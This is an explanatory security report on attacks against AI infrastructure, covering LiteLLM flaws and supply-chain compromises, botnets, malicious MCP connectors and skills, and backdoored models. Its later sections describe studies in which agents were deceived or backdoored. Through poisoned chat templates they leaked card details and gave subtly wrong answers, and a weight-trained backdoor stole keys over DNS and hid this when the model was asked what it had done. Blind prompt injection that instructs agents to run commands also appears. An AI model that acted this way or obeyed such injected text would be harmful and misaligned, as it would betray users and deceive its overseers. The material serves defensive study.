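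LiteLLM's custom filters had a flaw, CVE-2026-59821. Anyone with the master key counts as an administrator and can write a filter, and LiteLLM ran the filter's code with full control of its machine or container. On a cloud server, this could also expose the credentials that the gateway uses in its owner's cloud account. On the 9.6% of gateways with a well-known default master key, a stranger could therefore reach the company's cloud account without a stolen login.

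Attackers could exploit a second flaw, CVE-2026-59822, without a valid key. When LiteLLM's MCP function failed to validate a caller's token, it created an unrestricted session instead of refusing the request, so any made-up token worked. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways. If the distributor had connected its supplier database through the gateway, a stranger could have called the tool that changes bank details.

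ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two more flaws, found by the security company Check Point. CVE-2026-35029 let any user, even one with read-only access, reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. CVE-2026-59823 let any user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server, which then received the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. Both flaws required an account on the gateway, so the main threats were dishonest employees and stolen staff logins. Version 1.83.9 fixed both flaws.

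### What decoys recorded

Wiz also ran decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, Ollama and other AI software for 90 days, and published the results in August 2026. Attackers used the made-up-token flaw to list the models that a gateway could reach. They also exploited CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in LiteLLM's test function for new MCP servers, by submitting a fake server whose start command installed a cryptocurrency miner. The fake server answered the test correctly, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection. The attackers deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little for an administrator to find.

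Exploiting CVE-2026-42271 normally requires a login, but attackers can bypass it by combining the vulnerability with a flaw in Starlette, a web component that LiteLLM uses. Wiz says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to this combination. Wiz also warns that any program that tests an MCP connection by running the configured command could be vulnerable in the same way.

Other attackers tried what Wiz calls blind prompt injection. The attacker sends text to an agent without knowing which tools it has or seeing what it does. The text instructs the agent to run a command that makes its machine look up an internet address the attacker controls. Each target gets a different address, so the lookup shows the attacker which agent ran the command. Wiz saw these attempts on decoys of Flowise, Open WebUI, Node-RED (an automation tool) and LangChain (a toolkit for building agents).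 After a successful lookup, the attackers had the machine download further commands from a public text-sharing site, and the sessions ended with another cryptocurrency miner.

Wiz did not capture the prompts. It reconstructed the one it publishes from the programs that ran on the decoys and from public guides to prompt injection. Flowise and Node-RED can run commands without a model, so an ordinary code execution flaw might explain some of the same traces. Wiz also does not say how many attacks it saw, overall or by type, so its study cannot show how common blind prompt injection is.

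In the study's third pattern, attackers searched for keys. On a LiteLLM decoy, no file on the disk contained the master key, so attackers who could already run code read it from the running program's memory. To do this, they needed to know how LiteLLM works internally or have a tool written by someone who did. On decoys that accepted the default key, attackers asked the model to name itself to learn whose paid service was behind the gateway. One intruder hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder, where an AI software administrator would expect to see files.

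Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, recorded a total of nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its worldwide network of AI decoys, according to its *Proof Over Prediction*. *Proof Over Prediction* also reports that attackers exploited a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. In some other cases attackers took no more than a day, according to Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. The same decoys also attracted attacks on a LiteLLM flaw from 2024.

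Zenity and Wiz agree that attackers know about LiteLLM and look for it. Zenity Labs' summary lists scanning, unauthorized model use and attacks on known LiteLLM flaws, but not the blind prompt injection that Wiz reported. Of Wiz's three patterns, blind prompt injection has the weakest support.

### The NadMesh botnet

In early July 2026, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin found a botnet that automates much of this. They named it NadMesh, after the phrase "n4d mesh controller" in its source code (QiAnXin XLab, *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, 2026). The operator's server searches Shodan for Ollama, n8n, Open WebUI, Langflow, the image tool ComfyUI and the demonstration tool Gradio, and puts the results near the front of its queue. Hijacked machines then scan those addresses, try to break in and infect whatever they can.

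Once inside, NadMesh collects AWS keys, passwords in environment variables, and tokens for Kubernetes, the software companies use to manage large groups of servers. It also lists the AI models on the machine and any connected MCP tools that could run commands or database queries. It installs itself in three separate ways, so if one is removed, the others can restore it.

Most of the weaknesses NadMesh exploits have nothing to do with AI. XLab lists more than 20, including unprotected Redis databases, exposed Docker controls, weak passwords and old flaws in business software. The main exception is the MCP server, to which NadMesh sends a request to run a command through one of the server's own tools. NadMesh is designed to find AI servers, but it often breaks into them through weaknesses unrelated to AI.

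The NadMesh operator's control panel displays 3,811 unique AWS keys, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). This total is the operator's own claim, and according to XLab it counts key identifiers, which would include expired keys and bait planted by researchers. The panel's last 100 records included 47 sets of stolen credentials and 41 lists of models. These records make it plausible that the botnet steals keys regularly, but they do not confirm the total. XLab describes NadMesh as still at an early stage. The botnet stops attacking addresses it classifies as decoys, so researchers who rely on decoys may see less of it than real companies do.

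### How much of this is specific to AI

Most of these flaws are also common in software that doesn't use language models, such as missing permission checks, files that strangers can read and input that the server runs as code. Check Point says that the two LiteLLM flaws it reported belong to "well understood classes of security error". After breaking in, attackers mostly did familiar things too, such as mining cryptocurrency, recruiting machines into botnets and stealing cloud keys.

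Tools that both store credentials and run code existed before workflow builders. Jenkins, which NadMesh also attacks, is a tool that developers have long used to build and release software. It stores credentials and has a console for running scripts. Companies learned to keep such tools behind a login and off the internet. Langflow and Flowise differ largely in who installs them. A data science team can connect a prototype to live business systems in an afternoon, and the people who patch the company's servers may not know it exists.

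AI changes what attackers gain from a break-in, because a stolen model key gives them immediate access to an expensive service that they can use to run their own agents. AI may also give defenders less time to respond, since attackers can use the same kind of coding agent that helped Wiz find flaws in LiteLLM. This second point is an inference, because none of these accounts shows that an AI wrote the exploits they describe.

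Blind prompt injection is the only technique here that depends on a model. It can work against a fully patched builder with no known flaws if outsiders can send text to an agent that has a tool for running commands. An administrator can remove the tool or require a login to reach the agent, but updating the software will not stop a model from following instructions in the text.

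## Compromised packages and add-ons

A company that installs compromised software can lose its keys even if it keeps its workflow builder, gateway and inference server off the public internet. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software, models or add-ons they trust.

Langflow and LiteLLM are Python programs that depend on many libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. An installer downloads these from PyPI, Python's public package index. Libraries often require other libraries, so an administrator who installs one package may get dozens. MCP servers come from similar indexes. Some agents also load skills, which are packaged instructions, often with code, for a particular task.

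A library normally runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. A compromised library in the plumbing parts distributor's gateway could therefore read all the model keys the gateway holds and send them out, even if the gateway accepted no connections from outsiders.

### The breach of the Trivy scanner

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They got in through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran to check for known software flaws while building its releases.

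The attack began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). One automated check ran with the project's own permissions even when an outsider had submitted the code. The intruder used it to steal a service account's access token. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) found that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects relied on that token. Proulx works for BoostSecurity, whose scanning tool had flagged the weakness in November 2025.

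Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to a copy of the Trivy advisory at GCVE, the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a valid token could have stolen the new credentials too. The attacker most likely regained access this way, although Proulx, writing the day after the next attack, still considered it an open question.

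At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used the service account to start publishing a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the GitHub add-on that runs Trivy. Companies whose build jobs referred to one of those labels began running the attackers' code without changing anything themselves. The code first copied whatever credentials it could find and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked ordinary. Aqua contained the attack about three hours later, but on 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

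Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links these events to a group called TeamPCP, which used credentials from each victim to reach the next. Between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, the group published malicious JavaScript packages and broke into the release process of another security company, Checkmarx.

### The part played by hackerbot-claw

Many reports blame the February theft on hackerbot-claw, an automated GitHub account that looked for badly configured projects and attacked them. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, describes hackerbot-claw as an autonomous agent that took the Trivy token. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a page by the Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy (ramimac), lists this claim as false and attributes the theft to a different account, MegaGame10418.

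The order of events supports McCarthy. MegaGame10418 submitted the code that stole the token on 27 February, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's main attack, according to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*.

It is less clear whether the same person controlled both accounts. A Trivy maintainer first concluded from the audit logs that they were "likely the same attacker". According to Stéphane Robert's personal blog, the maintainer based that view on the country code, the identifier of the software that made the requests, and a fingerprint of the token. Proulx adds that on 28 February the stolen service account created branches, or parallel copies of the code, named with the same pair of emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its own submissions.

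Aqua's later post-mortem, which ramimac quotes, reached the opposite conclusion and found that hackerbot-claw's software identifier and behaviour differed from those in the other events. Aqua had more time by then, so this finding probably deserves more weight, though the matching emoji remain unexplained. On the present evidence, hackerbot-claw attacked Trivy at about the same time but did not steal the token. It has no role in the March releases in either account.

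### How the malicious LiteLLM versions worked

LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer identify two further mistakes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read those passwords.

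The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

Both versions contained the same malware. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Datadog found that the malware also tried to spread through any Kubernetes cluster it could log in to, and installed a program that regularly checked for more code to run.

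In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the malware in the file that runs the gateway's server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a ".pth" file. Python runs any executable lines in such files whenever it starts, so the malware ran alongside every Python program in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM. If a developer at the distributor had installed an agent toolkit that required LiteLLM, running an unrelated spreadsheet script afterwards would have exposed the developer's passwords.

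This second method also led to the attack's discovery. A bug made the malware start new processes uncontrollably, which crashed machines and led engineers to the package.

Users of LiteLLM's hosted service and of its official Docker image, a ready-made installation of the gateway, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, later said the compromise had affected it.

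### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM states that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them at about 11:19 UTC. An alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff add that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, and LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

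The last of these times is consistent with the others, because a quarantine blocks new downloads and deletion follows later. The 16:00 limit sets a cautious window for checking logs, and the packages were not necessarily available throughout it. However, the two quarantine times cannot both be right.

The security company Integrity360 reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after it crashed their system. If the 40-minute figure were correct, PyPI would have quarantined the packages half an hour before the discovery that supposedly exposed them. The NHS time fits better, but the evidence is inconclusive. Either way, a company checking its own records should use LiteLLM's longer window, because the company's build systems may have kept a copy of the packages.

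### What the estimate of 2,500 organisations measures

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK reported that the March attack had exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated build pipelines. Its list included Amazon Web Services, Siemens and Volkswagen. SecurityWeek repeated the number of companies in its headline, *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. CloudSEK's report also advertises its product for monitoring exposed AI systems, but the company warns that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every company listed.

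The figures come from an archive of stolen files, which several firms have examined. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes the archive that the security company Hudson Rock obtained, and SOCRadar analysed records for individual organisations.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the archive |
| 118,829 | Files that record a single run of a build system and match a business |
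| 2,488 | Business domains that those runs match |
| 2,188 | Organisations in the records SOCRadar analysed |
| 2,085 | Organisations in those records with data collected before 24 March |

The 434,000 "pipelines" CloudSEK reported are almost certainly files. One pipeline can run many times a day and leave a file each time, so the number of pipelines must be far lower.

About 95% of the organisations in SOCRadar's records had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attack on Trivy began. Most of the organisations were therefore victims of the Trivy attack, and some may never have used LiteLLM. SecurityWeek later added a note to this effect. Only 103 organisations first appeared in the records on 24 March. Even that number is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because some of the earlier victims may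 also have installed LiteLLM and the records are only a sample.

Being on the list can also mean very little. Volkswagen appears with 2,242 build runs and no exposed secrets. Another entry has 3,459 secrets from six files, which may only mean that one system printed its settings at length. But some of the credentials were useful to criminals. SOCRadar found Amazon cloud keys from 321 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157. It also reports that the European Union's cyber security service traced the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy attack.

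### The October compromise

LiteLLM's second compromise began with a mistake in May. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own reconstruction of the attack. It replaces earlier company updates, parts of which proved inaccurate or incomplete. It does not repeat the early theory, reported by Help Net Security, that intruders took engineers' tokens from a gateway's logs.

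On 27 May 2026, a LiteLLM employee published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company soon noticed the error, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

The agents on this platform wrote code and submitted it to GitHub, so the platform held a GitHub token. The agents needed permission only to propose changes, but the company had given them a token from the account of the owner of its GitHub organisation. On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform, took the token and gained control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. The token also let the attacker skip the second login check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

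The attacker then ran jobs in internal repositories that copied out other credentials, including two engineers' tokens. On other internal systems, the attacker searched mainly for keys to AI model providers.

The attacker wanted LiteLLM's release system to fetch its code from a malicious repository so they could publish a poisoned release. They first proposed this as an ordinary change but could not get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement and made the change.

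Releases normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule, but that this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

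Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI's copy frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20, because the company had to wake the people who had access to them. The official Docker image, which had been the safe choice in March, also carried the malware this time.

*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware stole credentials and loaded tools for remote code execution. Like version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads and says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The download count cannot confirm that estimate, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day for one company, and a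 single download can end up on several machines.

The evidence that the attacker used the stolen credentials is stronger. Within about four and a half hours of the release, Wiz saw someone trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to find out which AI models each account could use, which is the usual preparation for LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

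### How the two root causes compare

In March, LiteLLM was the victim of a supply-chain attack. An outside tool turned malicious, and LiteLLM's build system had left its publishing passwords where that tool could read them. The October attacker didn't need a malicious tool, because LiteLLM had published the first key itself and had attached a far too powerful token to the system that key opened.

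After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build process, began replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones and started signing its Docker images. These changes addressed the route the attackers had taken. They offered little protection in October, because the attacker controlled accounts authorized to run the new process. A signature can show that an image came from the official system, but that system produced the poisoned image, so a signature would not have exposed it.

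Both attacks nevertheless depended on an incomplete response to a known leak. Aqua knew in early March that someone had stolen a token, and LiteLLM knew in May that it had exposed a key. Each company had weeks or months to disable the credential but did not fully do so. For a company like the distributor, the need to disable leaked credentials is a more practical lesson than the details of the malware, because passwords that a poisoned package has already sent out can still be used after the package is deleted.

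The attacks also complicate the advice to patch quickly, because in both cases only companies that installed the newest version within hours were at risk.

### Agents that install packages nobody owns

Attackers can sometimes get their code installed without breaking into a trusted project. Some companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to help AI agents understand their documentation. In August 2026, Israeli researchers reported that some of these files included instructions for agents to install packages that did not exist. Anyone could register the missing names and supply the code.

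According to the Bosnian news site Mondo, researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them. In 120 of the files (about 1.5%), they found 227 risky commands that either installed an unregistered package or contacted an unregistered web domain.

The researchers then registered several of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless code that reported back when it ran. The first report came from inside a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and several dozen followed from other companies. The researchers examined which programs had started the installations and identified Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents involved.

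The experiment proves that agents inside large companies install and run such packages, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents read the same instructions and ignored them. A person who copied the command from the documentation would have run the same code, but an agent may do it as one small step in setting up a project, without anyone looking at the package's name. Security software may detect only a developer's usual tool installing something from a public index.

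Criminals have exploited the same weakness at least once. The llms.txt file of Clerk, a login software provider, named an unregistered package, and someone registered the name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since fixed the problem, and it is not known whether the package infected anyone.

The distributor's invoice agent has no tool for installing software, so it would be safe from this trick, but a coding agent that its developers use to maintain the workflow would be vulnerable.

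### A malicious connector and malicious skills

The best-known malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark. Its developer had no connection with the company behind Postmark. Koi Security, which sells tools for vetting add-ons, reported in September 2025 that the first fifteen versions had worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled.

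The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads led to real use, so its estimate that around 300 organisations were using the package is little more than a guess.

An attack like this can work without a stolen password or a mistake by the model. If the distributor's agent had used the connector to reply to suppliers, every reply would have arrived normally while a stranger received a copy, including any bank details. Inspecting the connector before installing it would not have caught the malicious line, which came in a later update.

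Skills can be easier to abuse, because a skill's author can put the attack in ordinary written instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can work with their files, email and messages. Its users share skills through a public registry, ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign.

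The attackers in that campaign disguised their skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and gave them professional-looking documentation. In it, they told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

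The 12% is the share of skills in the registry that were malicious. The share of OpenClaw users who installed one may be different, since one group can upload hundreds of skills that hardly anyone downloads.

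## Model files with hidden behaviour

A company whose software is all genuine can still download a model that someone has tampered with. The plumbing parts distributor got its invoice model from a public hub, where anyone can upload a file under a well-known model's name. An attacker can alter the weights, the prompt template (called a chat template in conversational models) or the code that runs when a program loads the model. Weights and templates can hold a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

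| Place | Who could alter it | When it takes effect | What a scanner can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in or beside the model file | Anyone who uploads a copy or can overwrite the original | When a program loads the model | Known malware and suspicious commands |
| Chat template | Anyone who uploads a copy or can overwrite the original, with no training needed | On every request, or only when a trigger appears | Readable text, though most scanners don't judge what it tells the model |
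| Weights | Anyone who trains the model further, or plants text in its training data | When the model meets the situation it was trained to react to | Numbers with no visible meaning |

### Code that runs on loading, and what safetensors stops

Many models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data. Opening a pickle file runs those instructions, so a malicious file can take over the machine before anyone prompts the model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that some models built with Keras, an AI toolkit, can also run code.

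The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only the weights and a description of their layout, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to run. The loader also rejects any file that contains data beyond the weights it lists. A safetensors model can still be dangerous to use, because the loader doesn't check what behaviour the weights produce, and the format doesn't cover the chat template, which is stored in a separate text file.

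The format also doesn't secure other files in the same repository. Some models come with their own Python code, and a setting called trust_remote_code controls whether the loader may run it. In July 2026, Zafran Security published details of flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library, that let a repository run its code despite this check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could give each step different content. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May.

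Scanners work best against this kind of tampering because there is code to find, but they still disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own scanner does not, and vice versa. Scanning is difficult partly because code inside a model file is often harmless, as Hugging Face notes. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and many language models are larger.

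### How a chat template can hold a backdoor

A language model receives a conversation as a single text, in which markers separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. A small program called the chat template assembles this text for every request. In GGUF, the usual file format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker downloads a model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result. The new lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template inserts a hidden instruction before the company's system prompt. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original, so ordinary testing shows nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim, because the victim's messages supply the trigger.

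Patching the inference server does not prevent this kind of backdoor, which only needs the template's text to reach the model, because a patched server still has to pass that text on. An older flaw, CVE-2024-34359, also let templates run programs on the machine through the llama-cpp-python library. According to JFrog, version 0.2.72 of the library closed that route, and Ollama does not run such code.

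### The chat-template experiments

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably such backdoors work. The researchers are from Fujitsu and Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. They tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean template and a poisoned one, with and without the trigger phrase.

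In the first experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" activated an instruction in the poisoned template to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. When only the phrase or only the poisoned template was present, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

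The second experiment made models insert a web address chosen by the attacker. They inserted it in 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when the model had to encode it. They never did so without the backdoor and its trigger. Three of the models gave similar results on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, so switching inference servers would not help.

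Users of a hosted model cannot change its template. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, therefore imitated the attack on closed models by putting the hidden instructions in the system prompt.

### What poisoned templates did to agents

Fogel and colleagues then put poisoned models into two widely used agents. One was Browser Use, which operates a web browser. Fields for a card number and security code triggered the hidden behaviour. In all four trials that reached a checkout page, the agent sent the shopper's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials without a checkout.

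The other agent, OpenHands, writes software. When a developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it added a script that stole login details from people who later opened the application. It did not mention the script in its explanation. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger and five without, and the applications produced without the trigger were clean.

The researchers measured the attack's success rate on two sets of simulated tasks, because a few trials prove that an attack is possible but give little idea of how often it succeeds. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work and travel, the attack success rate was 69% for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The rate was lower for Qwen3-8B because the model often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning,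 not because it refused.

On the other set, Agent Security Bench, the attack worked in 83% of Mistral-8B's runs and 34% of GPT-OSS-20B's. The 34% figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because GPT-OSS-20B selected the attacker's tool in 17% of runs even with a clean template.

The defences in these tests look for malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool results, so they made almost no difference against a template that put its instruction into the system prompt. One defence cut the attack success rate against Mistral-8B to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

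A phrase such as "invoice number" would be an effective trigger against the distributor, because nearly every supplier's email contains it. The attacker would still have to guess what the agent can do. The researchers' hidden instruction named a tool they knew Browser Use had, but a stranger who uploads a general-purpose model cannot see the distributor's tool for changing bank details. A vaguer instruction might work, but the experiments do not show how often.

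### What Hugging Face's scans missed

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to test its checks. The site's scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous code raised no warnings, though the published evidence is a screenshot of one model's completed scan. The lack of warnings is unsurprising because a poisoned template contains only ordinary template commands and English sentences.

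Reading the template on the hub's website may not help either. Pillar Security (2025) found that the site could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models. Neither company classed it as a flaw in its platform, and both left users to vet what they download.

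A company can extract the template from its own copy and compare it with the one the original developer published. This catches every change, including legitimate ones such as a company's own safety instructions, so someone has to read the differences. A scanner could instead search for the typical pattern, in which the template checks the user's words and then adds a new system instruction. An attacker who expects such a scan can encode the trigger phrase or spread the logic over several parts of the template to avoid detection.

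### Data theft trained into the weights

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) puts the malicious behaviour in the model's weights, which people cannot read as they can a template. Both researchers work for JFrog, which sells model scanning, but scanning a file cannot detect their attack.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,847 example conversations took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max computer. The training produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people often share separately from the main model.

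The hidden behaviour appeared only when the model had a shell tool, which lets an agent run commands on its machine, so a company that tested the model as a plain chatbot would have seen nothing unusual. On the first turn of a conversation, the model ran a command that read a secret key from the machine's settings. The command sent the key out through DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, by hiding it in the names it looked up. The model then answered the user's question normally.

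The researchers combined five formats for calling tools with nine machine set-ups, which made 45 tests.

| Situation | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell tool present and theft possible | 25 | The model issued the command every time; in five tests the lookup timed out |
| Shell tool present, but no key, no network or no lookup program | 15 | The command ran or failed quietly and sent nothing |
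| No shell tool | 5 | No false activation |

The unmodified model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison tests. However, five tests without a shell tool are too few to establish a false-activation rate. A backdoor that activates in every agent with a shell is also less selective than one triggered by a secret phrase.

System prompts that forbade unrequested commands did not stop the theft in any of 20 trials. In ten trials where the researchers asked the model what it had done, its answers never disclosed the theft. Behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS, the theft succeeded in five of six tool formats. The theft failed when the DNS server resolved only approved names.

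The attack has practical limits. Haryati and Zychlinski tested one model at one size, with a fake key under a name they had chosen in advance. The command needed a particular lookup program on the machine. In a tool format absent from the training data, the hidden behaviour appeared in only two of nine tests. The model also used exactly the same command each time, so defenders who knew about it could search for it. As with the unregistered packages, the attack would put the distributor's coding agent at risk, but not its invoice agent.

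A company that checks only the original model can miss a backdoor in the weights that compression activates. *Mind the Gap* describes models trained to behave well at full precision and badly once someone compresses them into the GGUF format. After conversion, the rate of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points. The person who compresses and uploads such a model may not know about the backdoor.

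### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without access to the model, by getting poisoned documents into its training data. Researchers used to assume this required a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on far more clean text. The number needed also stayed nearly constant in their fine-tuning experiments.

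Fine-tuning examples pair each invoice with the correct output, and a supplier controls only the invoice, so the result does not mean that 250 bad invoices would poison the distributor's model. An outsider would probably also need access to the outputs, or a way to make the company's staff record wrong ones. A company that fine-tunes on a ready-made dataset from a public hub takes a larger risk, because a stranger wrote both the inputs and the outputs.

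Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year. The behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning, training from human feedback and training on adversarial examples. This does not prove that every backdoor survives, and Haryati and Zychlinski did not retrain their own model to find out. A backdoor in a poisoned template stays until someone replaces the template, because fine-tuning changes only the weights.

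### Malicious models found on public hubs

Most known malicious uploads rely on code. An early JFrog scan of Hugging Face flagged around 100 models, about a fifth of which could give an outsider remote access to the user's machine. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that security researchers may have uploaded some of these.

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but the attackers probably inflated that number.

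In November, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials. The agent leaked its operator's keys when it tested the first model on its own machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a later upload contained no weights and that Hugging Face gave no warning about it. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Template attacks outside the laboratory are newer. Hugging Face hosted about 157,000 GGUF models in January 2026. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined their templates for the data analysis company Splunk and called poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". He identified roughly 50 distinct templates, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April. Growth over three months is unlikely to explain that gap, so his method may have merged or missed many templates.

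*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories that found five with malicious templates, from two accounts. Düzgün also publishes a free scanner for files with malicious templates.

One account attached a Windows program for spying and password theft to the end of two GGUF files, in a part that model software never reads. Days later, it changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would extract and start the program. Loading the models did no harm unless the user then ran that command. The other account's three models responded to the words "What is" with an instruction for any agent with a command tool to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

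The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and early copies of the first two models lacked the malicious template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found a copy of one model still available from Ollama.

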